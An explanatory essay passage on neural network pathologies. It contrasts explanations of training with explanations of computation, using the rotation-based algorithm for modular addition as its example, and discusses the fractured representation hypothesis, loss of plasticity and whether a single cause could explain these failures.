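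Explanations of training and explanations of computation also answer different questions. In the network that adds modulo 113, weight decay helps to explain why a general rule replaced memorised answers. It does not describe the rule. Nanda and colleagues, who analysed a similar network in 2023, found that it turns each number into a rotation and combines the two. If the number a becomes a rotation by the angle 2πka/113, for some whole number k, then rotating by a and then by b gives

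2πka/113 + 2πkb/113 = 2πk(a + b)/113

A full turn returns to the same position, so subtracting 113 from the sum doesn't change the result, as modular addition requires. We could know this algorithm without knowing why training produced it, and vice versa.

The fractured representation hypothesis holds that fixed objectives produce disorganised networks, which use several mechanisms for one concept, and that this limits what they can learn or create. Probing a finished network provides evidence only about its internal organisation. To link that organisation to training, researchers would need to probe the same network repeatedly as it learns, while varying the objective or the weight decay. Testing whether it limits later learning would require training organised and disorganised networks on the same new task.

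Pathologies may not have a single explanation. The term groups failures by how they depart from what people expected of a network, which gives no reason to expect them to share a mechanism. If loss of plasticity alone has several independent causes, a single cause for all pathologies is unlikely. Lyle and colleagues made progress on plasticity loss without a unified theory, by finding a remedy for each mechanism and then combining the remedies.

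A defender of a single explanation could reply that the training objective is the common cause. The loss depends only on the network's outputs on the training data, so it does not directly penalise idle layers, shortcuts, leftover information about tense or a disorganised representation of a skull. This applies to many of the failures but explains little about any one of them, because a network trained on the same kind of objective also found a general rule for modular addition. It also does not explain loss of plasticity, where the network fails to reduce the loss, which is what the objective rewards. A unifying theory would have to predict from the data, architecture and training settings which of these failures a network will develop.
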